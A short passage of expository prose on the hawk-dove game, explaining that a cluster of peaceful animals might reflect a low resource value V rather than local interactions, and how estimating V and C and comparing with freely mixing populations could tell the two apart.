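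Finding peaceful neighbours together would not be enough to show the spatial effect, because they might live where food is hardly worth fighting over. V would be lower there, and even a well-mixed population would have fewer hawks. To tell whether local interactions or a low V explains the cluster, a researcher would need to estimate V and C in each place and, ideally, compare the animals with others that compete for the same resource but mix freely.
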